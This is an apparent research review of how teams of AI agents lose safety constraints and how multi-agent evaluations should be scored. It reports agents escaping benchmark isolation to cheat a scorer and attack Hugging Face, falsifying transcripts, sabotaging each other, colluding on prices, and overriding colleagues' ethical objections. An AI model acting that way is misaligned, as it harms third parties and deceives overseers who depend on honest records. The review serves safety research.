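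*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), a position paper, calls the gradual loss of constraints "constraint drift". It proposes storing constraints as signed records that subagents inherit, and checking them before critical actions. That would suit the €10,000 rule, which software can check easily, but a rule against exploiting poor borrowers would be much harder to enforce this way.

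### Objections that don't change the outcome

The second proposed cause is that teams fail to act when a member notices a problem. On Loan Profit, the single agent refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed transparent loans and financial education instead. In the team, some agents raised ethical concerns, but the final plan still targeted areas with household incomes below $45,000 and offered automatic refinancing to customers who might otherwise pay off their loans. The objections led only to a new section in the plan on documenting the bank's reasons in case regulators asked. In other consultancy runs, agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected and then stopped including them in the conversation.

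In the software teams, reviewers tended to defer. In one news run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the ranking agent to approve it. The ranking agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, because each assumes that someone else is checking.

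Transcripts like these show that such failures occur, but not how much of the gap they explain. Srinivasan and colleagues tested review more directly by adding it to teams that had none. They tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the project manager. None of these reliably made teams as safe as the single agent, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

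### When safety is nobody's job

People are less likely to prevent a harm when others could do it instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for this effect in software teams of a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. They used five Claude models and ran each configuration about 30 times per model.

A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results, or tried to fix them. If teams are less safe because they do these things less often, the safety gap should be smaller between teams and single agents that behaved alike. A regression makes this comparison by adding the three behaviours as controls, one at a time.

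| Behaviours taken into account | Single agent's lead, sepsis | Single agent's lead, news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Testing | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 | 11.3 |
| Testing, noticing and trying to fix it | 3.9 | 10.4 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the sepsis gap, or (24.1 − 3.9)/24.1, but only 16% of the news gap, and the news share isn't statistically significant (p = 0.055). Diffusion of responsibility may therefore explain most of the gap for sepsis but little of it for news.

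Even the 84% is uncertain. Srinivasan and colleagues observed the three behaviours but didn't assign them, so something else could have caused both the behaviour and the score. The language model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, which may have made it more likely to identify a serious attempt at a fix in a successful run. It had to support every positive finding with a quotation, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

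Changing who was responsible is a better test, because the researchers controlled it. They had the project manager make one coder the safety lead, with permission to edit any file. This raised the average sepsis score by 26.4 points, slightly more than the original gap, but the news score by only 1.5 points. When the project manager also wrote a document of safety requirements, the gains were 31.8 and 8.5 points. The document probably worked differently, since on its own it improved the sepsis score without making agents test more or find more problems. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

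Agents may also skip a check because it costs them something and mainly helps others. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with an idea from economics. Suppose a check is worth ΔY to the team and costs the agent κ. The team benefits if ΔY > κ. But if the agent gets only a share α of the benefit, checking pays off for the agent only if

αΔY > κ.

In Malenfant's game, an agent could pay to reveal a hidden danger to a teammate. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its own share of the benefit fell just short of the cost, although the team would have gained. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying would leave it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%. The experiment shows that models can respond to such incentives. It doesn't show that these incentives are why teams drop constraints, because the agents in the game knew their exact payoffs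 and coders in a software team don't.

Results for newer models suggest that agents are better at resisting a teammate who behaves badly than at noticing work that nobody has been assigned. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu et al., 2026) tested models in teams of two to five with a scripted teammate. Five flagship models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed at least 93% of the tests in which the teammate pushed for an unsafe shortcut or hid misconduct. When the team needed something that was nobody's assigned job, their scores ranged from 54% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 87% for GPT-6 Astra. This second group of tests covers struggling colleagues and unassigned tasks in general, not just safety problems. The paper also found that larger teams approved more unsafe actions and left more misconduct unreported.

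### Agents that give in to a group

An agent that notices a problem may still give in if the others disagree. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested how models respond when told that other AI systems have agreed on a wrong answer. The model had to find an identifier by linking three facts in a set of computer logs, and the prompt always suggested a wrong identifier first. The prompt also described zero to five auditors who would check the answer. When there were two or more, it claimed they had all agreed on the wrong identifier.

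Shehata and Li ran 22,500 trials, using 300 background texts from three benchmarks, 25 combinations of auditors, and three models. The table shows accuracy with texts from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants.

| Auditors described in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| One, with no stated opinion | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| Two, agreed on the wrong answer | 43% | 59% | 100% |
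| Three, agreed on the wrong answer | 50% | 76% | 100% |
| Five, agreed on the wrong answer | 53% | 76% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 did even worse on the other two sets of texts. With two auditors, its accuracy fell from 100% to 23% on one and from 98% to 9% on the other. On the first of these, its reasoning still included much of the evidence for the right answer, so it often answered against evidence it had already found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong answer in any condition.

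"Bystander effect" is a poor name for this. The classic effect gets stronger as the group grows, whereas here accuracy partly recovered between two auditors and five. Shehata and Li conclude that GPT-5.4 reaches its limit at two auditors, but the two-auditor prompt is also the first to include a claim that the auditors agree. The experiment has no condition in which a single auditor endorses the wrong answer or two auditors express no opinion, so it can't separate the effect of the number of auditors from the effect of their agreement. Agreement probably matters more, since adding one silent auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and texts. In the ninth, however, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

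The auditors existed only in the prompt, and the task had a factual answer with no ethical side. The results make it plausible that a reviewer would defer to a group, but they don't show how often this happens in a working team. Giving in to a group also can't be the only reason that teams drop constraints, because Sonnet 4.6 resisted the false consensus and its teams still scored about 14 points below a single agent on Srinivasan and colleagues' news task. A coder may fail without any pressure from others if its assignment omits the constraint.

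Discussion can make agents more permissive or stricter. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that six models were more willing to accept directly harming one person to help many others when they discussed the dilemma in groups of two or three. *CuriousTogether* (2026) found that groups were stricter than single agents on a different set of moral questions, many about whether an excuse is reasonable. Single agents mostly judged the behaviour acceptable, while groups mostly judged it unacceptable. The groups caught more subtle rule violations but also rejected some good excuses.

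### Whether a better-aligned model closes the gap

If teams dropped constraints only because the underlying model was poorly aligned, a better model would solve the problem. Shen and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically evaluated for safety as an agent. They fitted a regression of the form

score = constant + β₁ × team + β₂ × newer + β₃ × (team × newer),

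where "team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap between a team and a single agent is then β₁ for Opus 4.1 and β₁ + β₃ for Opus 4.5. If the newer model just made every system more cautious by the same amount, β₂ would be positive and β₃ would be zero. If it closed the gap, β₃ would cancel out β₁.

These are the results for ethics scores:

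| Tasks | Gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Single agent's improvement (β₂) | Change in the gap (β₃) | Gap with Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | +0.213 | −0.000 | −0.142 |

The gap nearly disappears for consultancy and sepsis. For news, the single agent and the team both improve by about 0.21, so the gap stays the same.

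Shen and colleagues infer that on the first two sets of tasks, the newer model specifically reduced the problems that arise in teams. A simpler explanation may be that the newer model was more cautious in every setting. Single agents using Opus 4.1 already had high ethics scores on many of these tasks and so had little room to improve, which means that general caution could raise the team's score much more than the single agent's and make β₃ large. On the news task, where the single agent had room to improve, both systems gained equally.

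The averages also hide some bad results. On two of the consultancy tasks, one about a car plant and one about election sentiment, Opus 4.5 teams still occasionally produced plans with very low ethics scores. On the software tasks, ethics scores fell as the number of agents rose from one to eight.

Models released after Opus 4.5 did not continue the improvement. Srinivasan and colleagues found these differences between the team's safety score and the single agent's, in percentage points:

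| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, has the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. An evaluator who tested its teams only on news would have missed the large sepsis gap. The figures aren't directly comparable with those of Shen and colleagues, who used different software to run the teams. Opus 4.1's sepsis gap was about 15 points in their experiment and 5 in this one, which suggests that the way researchers set up a team can affect the gap as much as changing the model.

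The evidence for other developers' models is mixed. Shen and colleagues found no overall gap between single agents and teams for GPT-4.1, but its ethics scores were already low when it worked alone, so a team could not score much lower. With GPT-5-Mini, single agents often did better on the business goal because agents in teams often failed to send emails or format them correctly.

OpenAI doesn't train its models on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT models against criteria from the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. Under those criteria, single agents and teams differed in only some scenarios, including Loan Profit (1.4 points, p = 0.03) and one about valuing an acquisition (0.3 points, p = 0.01). Even if no real differences existed, testing ten scenarios would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about a quarter of the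 time. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so their results don't show whether newer models from other companies have the problem.

### "Alignment does not compose"

Shen and colleagues conclude that "alignment does not compose by default", meaning that a team of aligned agents isn't necessarily aligned. Großmann (2026) drops the qualifier in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, writing that alignment "does not compose".

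Teams are not always less aligned than single agents. The gap almost vanished for Opus 4.5 on the consultancy tasks, and GPT-4.1 had no overall gap. Arora and colleagues found that all four of their GPT-4o teams completed fewer harmful website tasks than a single agent.

The evidence supports the claim that good behaviour by a single agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a team. On Loan Profit, Opus 4.1 had a perfect ethics score alone but scored 0.35 in a team. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a similar failure in larger groups, based on nine models. Agents that were individually aligned could end up in a stable misaligned state when the majority influenced them.

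Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites, including Shen and colleagues', shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Opus 4.1 may already have had a flaw that showed only when the task was split among a team of agents. Researchers could test this by giving a single agent exactly the instructions and history that a subagent received, much as Ding and colleagues did for desktop tasks. If the single agent made the same mistake, the fault would lie in how the model responds to narrow instructions, not in how agents interact.

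Whether a team of perfectly aligned agents could fail depends on what "perfectly aligned" means. An orchestrator might care about the €10,000 rule but forget to pass it on, and the paying subagent can't follow a rule it has never seen. If alignment is only about intentions, every agent in that team could be perfectly aligned and the company would still lose money. If it also requires agents to pass on every relevant constraint and ask about any that might be missing, this failure is impossible by definition, but probably no current model meets that standard.

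The objection matters less in practice, because evaluators never start with a perfectly aligned model. They have a model that did well in single-agent tests and need to know how well those results predict a team's behavior. On the sepsis task, a prediction based on the single agent would have been wrong by 1 to 59 points, depending on the model.

How the team divides responsibility can greatly change that error. After adding a safety lead and a safety document, Mythos Preview's teams went from about 60 points below the single agent on the sepsis task to about 25 points above it. The same changes left Opus 4.6's teams 8 points below the single agent on the news task, so a company that makes these changes would still need to test its own team.

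## What changes when agents that were tested apart can communicate

In most safety tests, an evaluator runs the same agent many times, scores each run and averages the scores. This assumes that the runs are isolated, so nothing one agent does affects what another sees or can do, and independent, so the result of one run doesn't help predict the result of another. Both assumptions fail if agents in different runs can communicate. Communication may change how often agents misbehave, which would make a score from isolated runs wrong for connected agents. It may also make the results of different runs correlated, so that they provide less information than the same number of independent runs would.

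### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it after six days on site at OpenAI.

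About 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking switched off for the test.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and this was usually how they came across each other. They tried to find a general method for getting the automatic scorer to pass them, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the scorer worked. They hadn't found such a method by 13 July.

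METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. It ran no experiments to check how hard these milestones were, and it acknowledges that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal. The claim is most convincing for experiments that produced information only after the agent running them had finished its task or ruined its chance of passing, because only other agents could then use the result. Agents that organised the work recruited volunteers with little budget left, sometimes under considerable pressure.

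### What the run-by-run scores would have measured

An agent that passed its task by using another agent's discovery would get the same capability score as one that solved the task alone. An agent that gave up its own task to help the group would score zero, however much the group learned from it. Communication can therefore make capability scores for individual runs too high or too low, and the scores alone don't show which.

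Propensity is even harder to estimate from the incident. About 700 of the 1,200 agents in contact with each other (58%) joined the attack, as did over 90% of the 533 that had been in contact for at least four hours beforehand. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total (METR gives only "tens of thousands"), 3.5% of all agents joined. None of these figures is an estimate of how often an isolated agent would attack a company, because the first two cover agents that were mostly looking for ways to cheat already, and the last includes thousands that were never in contact with the others.

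The rate also depended on what a single agent found. About 20% of the agents in contact were taking part until one made a breakthrough, and participation then rose quickly to over 90%. If that agent's run had ended a day earlier, hundreds of others might have received better propensity scores with the same model and instructions.

Some agents justified their own behaviour by pointing to their peers'. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Occasionally, contact with peers restrained an agent. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. But ethical objections rarely stopped an agent, and METR found none that tried to alert a human.

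We can't tell how much of the attack was due to communication, because there was no comparison group of similar agents that couldn't communicate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) suggests that agents already inclined to cheat may have been easier to influence, since their peers' behaviour helped to justify their own. A shared goal may have mattered more than loyalty to peers. When METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

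The agents also falsified some records that an evaluator would use for scoring. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of them were small tests, but agents shared the technique, so one agent's discovery affected the records of many runs.

The count of roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board came from a simple text search, so it is more reliable than the figure of 700 attackers, which depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of very long transcripts. METR delegated most of its analysis to agents running on that model and caught them making errors. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had given a misleading account.

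### How much information connected runs contain

Suppose an evaluator records a 1 for each run in which an agent breaks a rule and a 0 for each run in which it doesn't. If the n runs are independent, the variance of the average is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single result. If every pair of runs has the same correlation r, the variance is larger. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives it as

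(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give the same variance. Setting this expression equal to σ²/n_eff and solving gives

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 1,200 runs with r = 0.05, this is

1,200 / (1 + 1,199 × 0.05) = 1,200 / 60.95 ≈ 19.7.

1,200 connected runs would contain about as much information as 20 independent ones. If agents broke the rule in half of the runs, the 95% interval for the true rate would be roughly 28% to 72%, compared with 47% to 53% for 1,200 independent runs. Doubling the connected runs to 2,400 would hardly help, because the effective sample size would rise only to 19.8 and can never exceed 1/r, which is 20.

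The 0.05 is only an illustration, because METR didn't estimate a correlation. One connected group wouldn't be enough to estimate it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines r as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If agents break the rule in half of all runs on average, an r of 0.05 means that the rate of rule-breaking varies between groups with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An evaluator who observes a single group sees one of these rates and can't tell how much the next group's rate would differ.

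The solution is to test several groups that cannot communicate with each other. Twenty such groups of 60 agents, with the same correlation inside each group, would have an effective sample size of about 304. But a group of 60 may not behave like a group of 1,200, so the more precise estimate may not apply to the larger group.

Real groups also won't have the same correlation between every pair of agents. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents with identical tasks formed teams, while others probably had little contact with each other. The clustered standard error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) handles this better because it estimates from the results how strongly the members of each group vary together. If a group's members always agree, the group counts as a single observation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also cautions that putting an effective sample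 size into the usual formula for a rate gives only a first approximation.

Results can be correlated even if the agents never communicate. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings provided only as much information as one to two independent ratings. Whatever causes a model to misjudge an item is likely to cause the same error again. Adding different items helps, but not much if all the agents communicate with each other.

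The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller case of connected runs, also in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21% for that model. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 11% to 35%.

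But they weren't independent. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and one of them left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used these. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions and notes that these weren't separate incidents, since most came from one agent's sustained activity. The true interval is therefore probably wider, though AISI's account doesn't give enough detail to calculate it.

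### Groups of Claude agents

Controlled experiments can isolate the effects of communication between agents better than incidents can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several such experiments, all with groups of Claude models.

In one experiment, 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, and another agent judged their findings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 10 per million), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3 per million). However, the separate agents were told to search only the projects' core code, and about half of the group's flaws were elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token within the core code. The separate agents also found nine flaws that the group missed.

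This experiment kept the model the same but changed communication, budget and search area together, so it can't show how much communication contributed. Anderson argues that coordination probably helps more in a real attack, where many agents can act before the defenders respond. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it because the agents were searching for flaws, not carrying out an attack.

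In a clearer comparison, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but the facts that only one agent had were decisive for the right one. The agents discussed the decision and voted. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. In 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

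The model and the total set of facts were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from dividing the facts among agents who then had to communicate them. An evaluator who assumes that a group of communicating agents knows everything its members know would have overestimated most of these groups. The test was deliberately difficult, though, because the shared facts always pointed to a wrong answer. Groups should do better when those facts point to the right one.

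Cutting off messages doesn't make copies of a model independent. When 30 agents building a game came online at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a pricing game, three to eight agents with identical costs each tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. An evaluator who wants isolated runs therefore has to separate everything the agents share, including any place where one agent can see the results of another's actions.

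Contact between agents can also produce behaviour that an isolated test cannot elicit. Anthropic told three copies of a model to convert the same program to three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. Each instruction was harmless, and an agent working alone would have had no rivals to sabotage. But copies of every model tested began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts. In 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

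In some runs, Mythos agents locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. A score based on how the run ended would count these runs as peaceful, even though at a company, an agent would still have locked out its colleagues.

These results show what groups of identical Claude agents can do in settings that Anthropic designed. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less alike, since they will have different histories and some will come from other developers.

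### The same agents in a different order

When agents work one after another, changing only their order can change the result. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents that judged credit applications: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the final decision. The model, the role instructions and the 5,760 invented applications stayed the same in every order.

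| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

With Llama 70B, the order alone decided the outcome for about 1,250 applications. This figure comes from the paper's full results, although its main text also gives a range of only 14 points for this model.

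Changing the order of the agents changes both what each one reads and which role makes the final decision. Bajaj and colleagues report that approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first, and that the roles' rates were much closer together when each worked alone. This suggests that the first opinion influenced the agents that read it. If order mattered only because a stricter risk manager had the final say, approval rates would probably have been lowest when it went last.

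The paper's broader claims are too strong. It argues that larger models make these effects worse because agents using them agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time. But those agents may have copied the first agent, or they may have reached the same decision anyway. The range also fell from 59 points with the smallest model to about 22 with the larger ones.

Preventing the agents from reading each other's opinions removes the effect of order, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions. When the four roles judged each application separately and another agent combined their opinions, the Llama 3B system approved 98.3% of applications, including about 95% of those from people with low credit scores. The Llama 70B system approved 81.7% and still distinguished between good and bad credit.

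The experiment had no agreed correct decision for each applicant, so its approval rates aren't safety scores. It also used fairly old open models and artificial applications. But it does show that testing a chain of agents in one order can be a poor guide to how the same agents behave in another. This fits Hagag and colleagues' finding that a team's topology affects how often it completes harmful tasks. The size of the effect in newer models or other kinds of work is unknown.

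### The same agents with different links

Agents usually communicate in text, but they can also exchange the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. A small trained component, the link, converts the sender's numbers into a form the receiver can use. Exchanging numbers instead of text saves tokens and time. It also lets developers change a team's behaviour by changing the link, without changing any of the agents.

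In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) compared text with learned links as ways for models to communicate in three small teams. The models, their roles and who sent information to whom stayed the same. They trained only the links, using harmless questions and answers. They then measured harmful compliance, which is how far a team fulfils harmful requests, from 0 to 100, averaged over four benchmarks.

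| Team | Text messages | Learned links |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Chain of three agents | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 |

The increase seems to occur because the receiver becomes less likely to start its answer with a refusal. In the two-agent team, the probability of starting with a refusal was 0.82 when the receiver worked alone, 0.84 when it received text and 0.29 when it received information through a link. Forcing the answer to start with "No" cut harmful compliance from 31.1 to 3.7. Lost context doesn't explain the increase, because every agent still received the full request. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that training on harmless questions rewards the links for getting the receiver to answer but not for preserving refusals.

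The cause may therefore be the training, not the use of numbers instead of words. We can't tell from this comparison, because the links were trained and the text channel wasn't. Links trained to preserve refusals might have been as safe as text. In a further experiment, Huzaifa and colleagues trained links that attackers had tampered with, rewarding them when the team avoided harmful compliance and still answered harmless questions correctly. This greatly reduced harmful compliance in all three teams, again without changing the agents.

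The effect varied, and in the team with a summariser, compliance fell on one of the four benchmarks, from 18.8 to 11.8. The study tested only small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models with stronger safety training might resist the change better.

Deliberate tampering had a much larger effect. When harmful examples made up about 10% of the links' training data, average compliance across the three teams rose from 27.9 to 58.2. Testing each agent separately wouldn't have revealed this, because the tampering didn't change the agents. A developer that uses such links would need to retest the whole team each time it retrains the links.

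## How results from many agents are combined into one score

After testing a team, an evaluator has to turn a long log of several agents' messages and actions into one score. The simpler method of testing each agent separately and combining the verdicts can fail even if every verdict is correct, because a team may be able to do things that none of its members can do alone.

### Safe parts can make an unsafe whole

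Suppose one agent in the invoice system can change the account number on a supplier's record but can't make payments. Another can pay suppliers, but only to the account on record. Neither agent alone can send the company's money to an account of its choice, but together they can, by changing the number and then paying the invoice.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a theorem about cases like this. Its model consists of a set of capabilities and a list of rules of the form "anyone with every capability in S also gets every capability in T". Here the capabilities are changing the account (A), making payments (B) and diverting money (C), and the only rule is {A, B} → {C}.

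The closure of a set X, written cl(X), is everything that someone who starts with X can reach. To compute it, start with X, add T for every rule whose S is already included, and repeat until nothing changes. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, X is safe when

cl(X) ∩ F = ∅,

which means that the closure contains nothing forbidden. With F = {C}, the three closures are

cl({A}) = {A}, cl({B}) = {B}, cl({A, B}) = {A, B, C}.

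The sets {A} and {B} are safe, but their union isn't. Spera's theorem is that combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one.

A team can reach something that no member could reach alone only if some rule requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required just one, anything the team could reach would follow from a single capability. The member with that capability could reach it alone, so testing the members separately would be enough. Spera looked for these joint requirements in 900 tool-use records from two public benchmarks and found them in 42.6%. They were ordinary steps in ordinary tasks, so this figure does not show that dangerous combinations are common.

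The counterexample is deliberately minimal, with three capabilities and one rule. Spera acknowledges that the effect isn't new, since logicians know it and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine harmless permissions. The theorem proves that safe parts can form an unsafe combination, but an evaluator has to know a given team's actual rules to tell whether it contains one.

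The theorem also covers only what a team can reach, not how likely the team is to reach it. A team that diverts money in every run gets the same verdict as one that could but never has. The model therefore can't give a propensity or risk score, and Spera leaves a version with probabilities as an open problem. The model also assumes that rules never fail, but a real agent may refuse, and two agents that can't affect each other's work may be unable to combine A and B.

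Even so, the model is useful for comparing configurations, because its verdict depends only on the team's total capabilities and therefore has scoring invariance. A single agent with both A and B is unsafe, and so is a team that divides them between two agents. Adding a helper with no new capabilities does not change the verdict.

Spera suggests listing the smallest unsafe sets in advance, here just {A, B}, and checking whether a proposed team covers any of them. However, the list can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities. To check a single team, it is simpler to compute the closure of everything its members can do.

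### What a safe whole implies about its parts

In Spera's model, if the whole is safe, its parts are too, because someone with both A and B can reach everything they could reach with A alone.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, prove a similar result for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. They describe what a skill s can do as G(s), the set of all ordered sequences of its distinct capabilities. If Q is the set of safe sequences and s₁ ⊕ s₂ means that the agent has loaded both skills, then

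G(s₁ ⊕ s₂) ⊆ Q ⟹ G(s₁) ⊆ Q and G(s₂) ⊆ Q.

The reverse doesn't hold, because loading both skills adds sequences that mix their capabilities. A skill with three capabilities has 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 sequences. Two such skills with no capabilities in common have 30 sequences when loaded separately and 1,956 when loaded together. Testing each skill alone would miss 1,926 of these.

Both results assume that adding a part never removes possibilities, but in real teams it often does. If the software lets the subagent that makes payments act only after a checking subagent approves, the team may be safe even though the payment subagent would be dangerous alone. Ding and colleagues found a milder case, in which a careful orchestrator reduced the harm done by a small model. A team's good score is therefore weak evidence that one of its members would be safe if used elsewhere.

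*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes failures by how the agents' interaction contributes to them, which determines how much separate tests can reveal. Testing agents separately can detect failures that would happen without any interaction, but it tends to understate failures that interaction makes worse. It can't detect failures that appear only when agents are combined, or failures such as collusion that by definition require at least two agents.

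*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks companies that deploy teams of agents to test for behaviour that emerges from interaction, even if every agent has passed its own evaluation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that failures of this kind often take time to develop, so the agents should interact over many rounds in a realistic setting.

### One record and seven scores

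Testing the whole team of agents together produces the right record to score, but the evaluator still has to choose an aggregation rule, the formula that turns that record into a number.

Suppose the invoice team's orchestrator and four subagents process 100 batches of invoices, taking 60 actions per batch. In 10 batches, the paying subagent orders a large payment without approval. Six of these payments go through, and the bank blocks the other four. In five other batches, the supplier-checking subagent emails a supplier's bank details to the wrong company. The team finishes 80 of the 100 batches.

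| Aggregation rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over actions | 15 violations / 6,000 actions | 0.25% |
| Mean over agents | 15 violations / (5 agents × 100 batches) | 3% |
| Final output only (payments made) | 6 / 100 batches | 6% |
| Worst agent | 10 / 100 batches | 10% |
| Any violation | 15 / 100 batches | 15% |
| Outcome by stage | Each batch counted once | 85% no violation, 4% blocked, 11% harm done |
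| Harm per completed task | 11 harmful acts / 80 finished batches | 0.14 per finished batch |

The violation rate for the same behaviour ranges from 0.25% to 15%, depending on the rule used to combine the agents' results. The rules measure different things, and several have legitimate uses. But an evaluator who used one rule for the single agent and another for the team could find almost any difference in their violation rates.

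Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate multi-agent security and found that 13 calculate an "attack success rate", but with different units and definitions of success. Suppose an attack takes over three of five agents in one run and corrupts six of their 40 messages. The success rate could be 60% per agent, 15% per message or 100% per run. Yang and colleagues recommend including the unit in the name, as in "per-run attack success rate", and defining exactly what counts as a success.

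### Averages that fall as the team grows

If one agent breaks a rule in a share p of tasks, and k helpers never break it, the mean over agents is

p / (k + 1).

If one agent has a violation rate of 10% per task and its nine helpers are harmless, the mean violation rate across the team is 1%. Over 100 tasks, the team commits the same 10 violations as the single agent and loses the company just as much money, but the evaluator divides the team's violations by 1,000 opportunities instead of 100.

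This dilution can happen without any intent to mislead. A developer might add an agent to format dates and another to keep a log, both for practical reasons, and each addition would improve the safety score.

An average over actions has the same weakness. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an unsafe-action rate for teams of M agents. If agent i takes Tᵢ actions, and vᵢₜ is 1 when its action t breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, the rate is

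U = (Σᵢ Σₜ vᵢₜ) / (Σᵢ Tᵢ).

Pooling all the agents' actions has the advantage that it doesn't matter which agent broke the rule, so relabelling the agents can't change the score. But adding harmless actions can improve the score by lowering the share of actions that are unsafe. The framework gives a system the lowest of five safety bands if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, and the highest if the rate is below 5%. A single agent that takes five actions, one of them unsafe, has a rate of 20%. If a team takes the same five actions plus 16 harmless database lookups, its rate is 1/21, or 4.8%. If the same thresholds applied to teams, the system would move from the lowest band to the highest.

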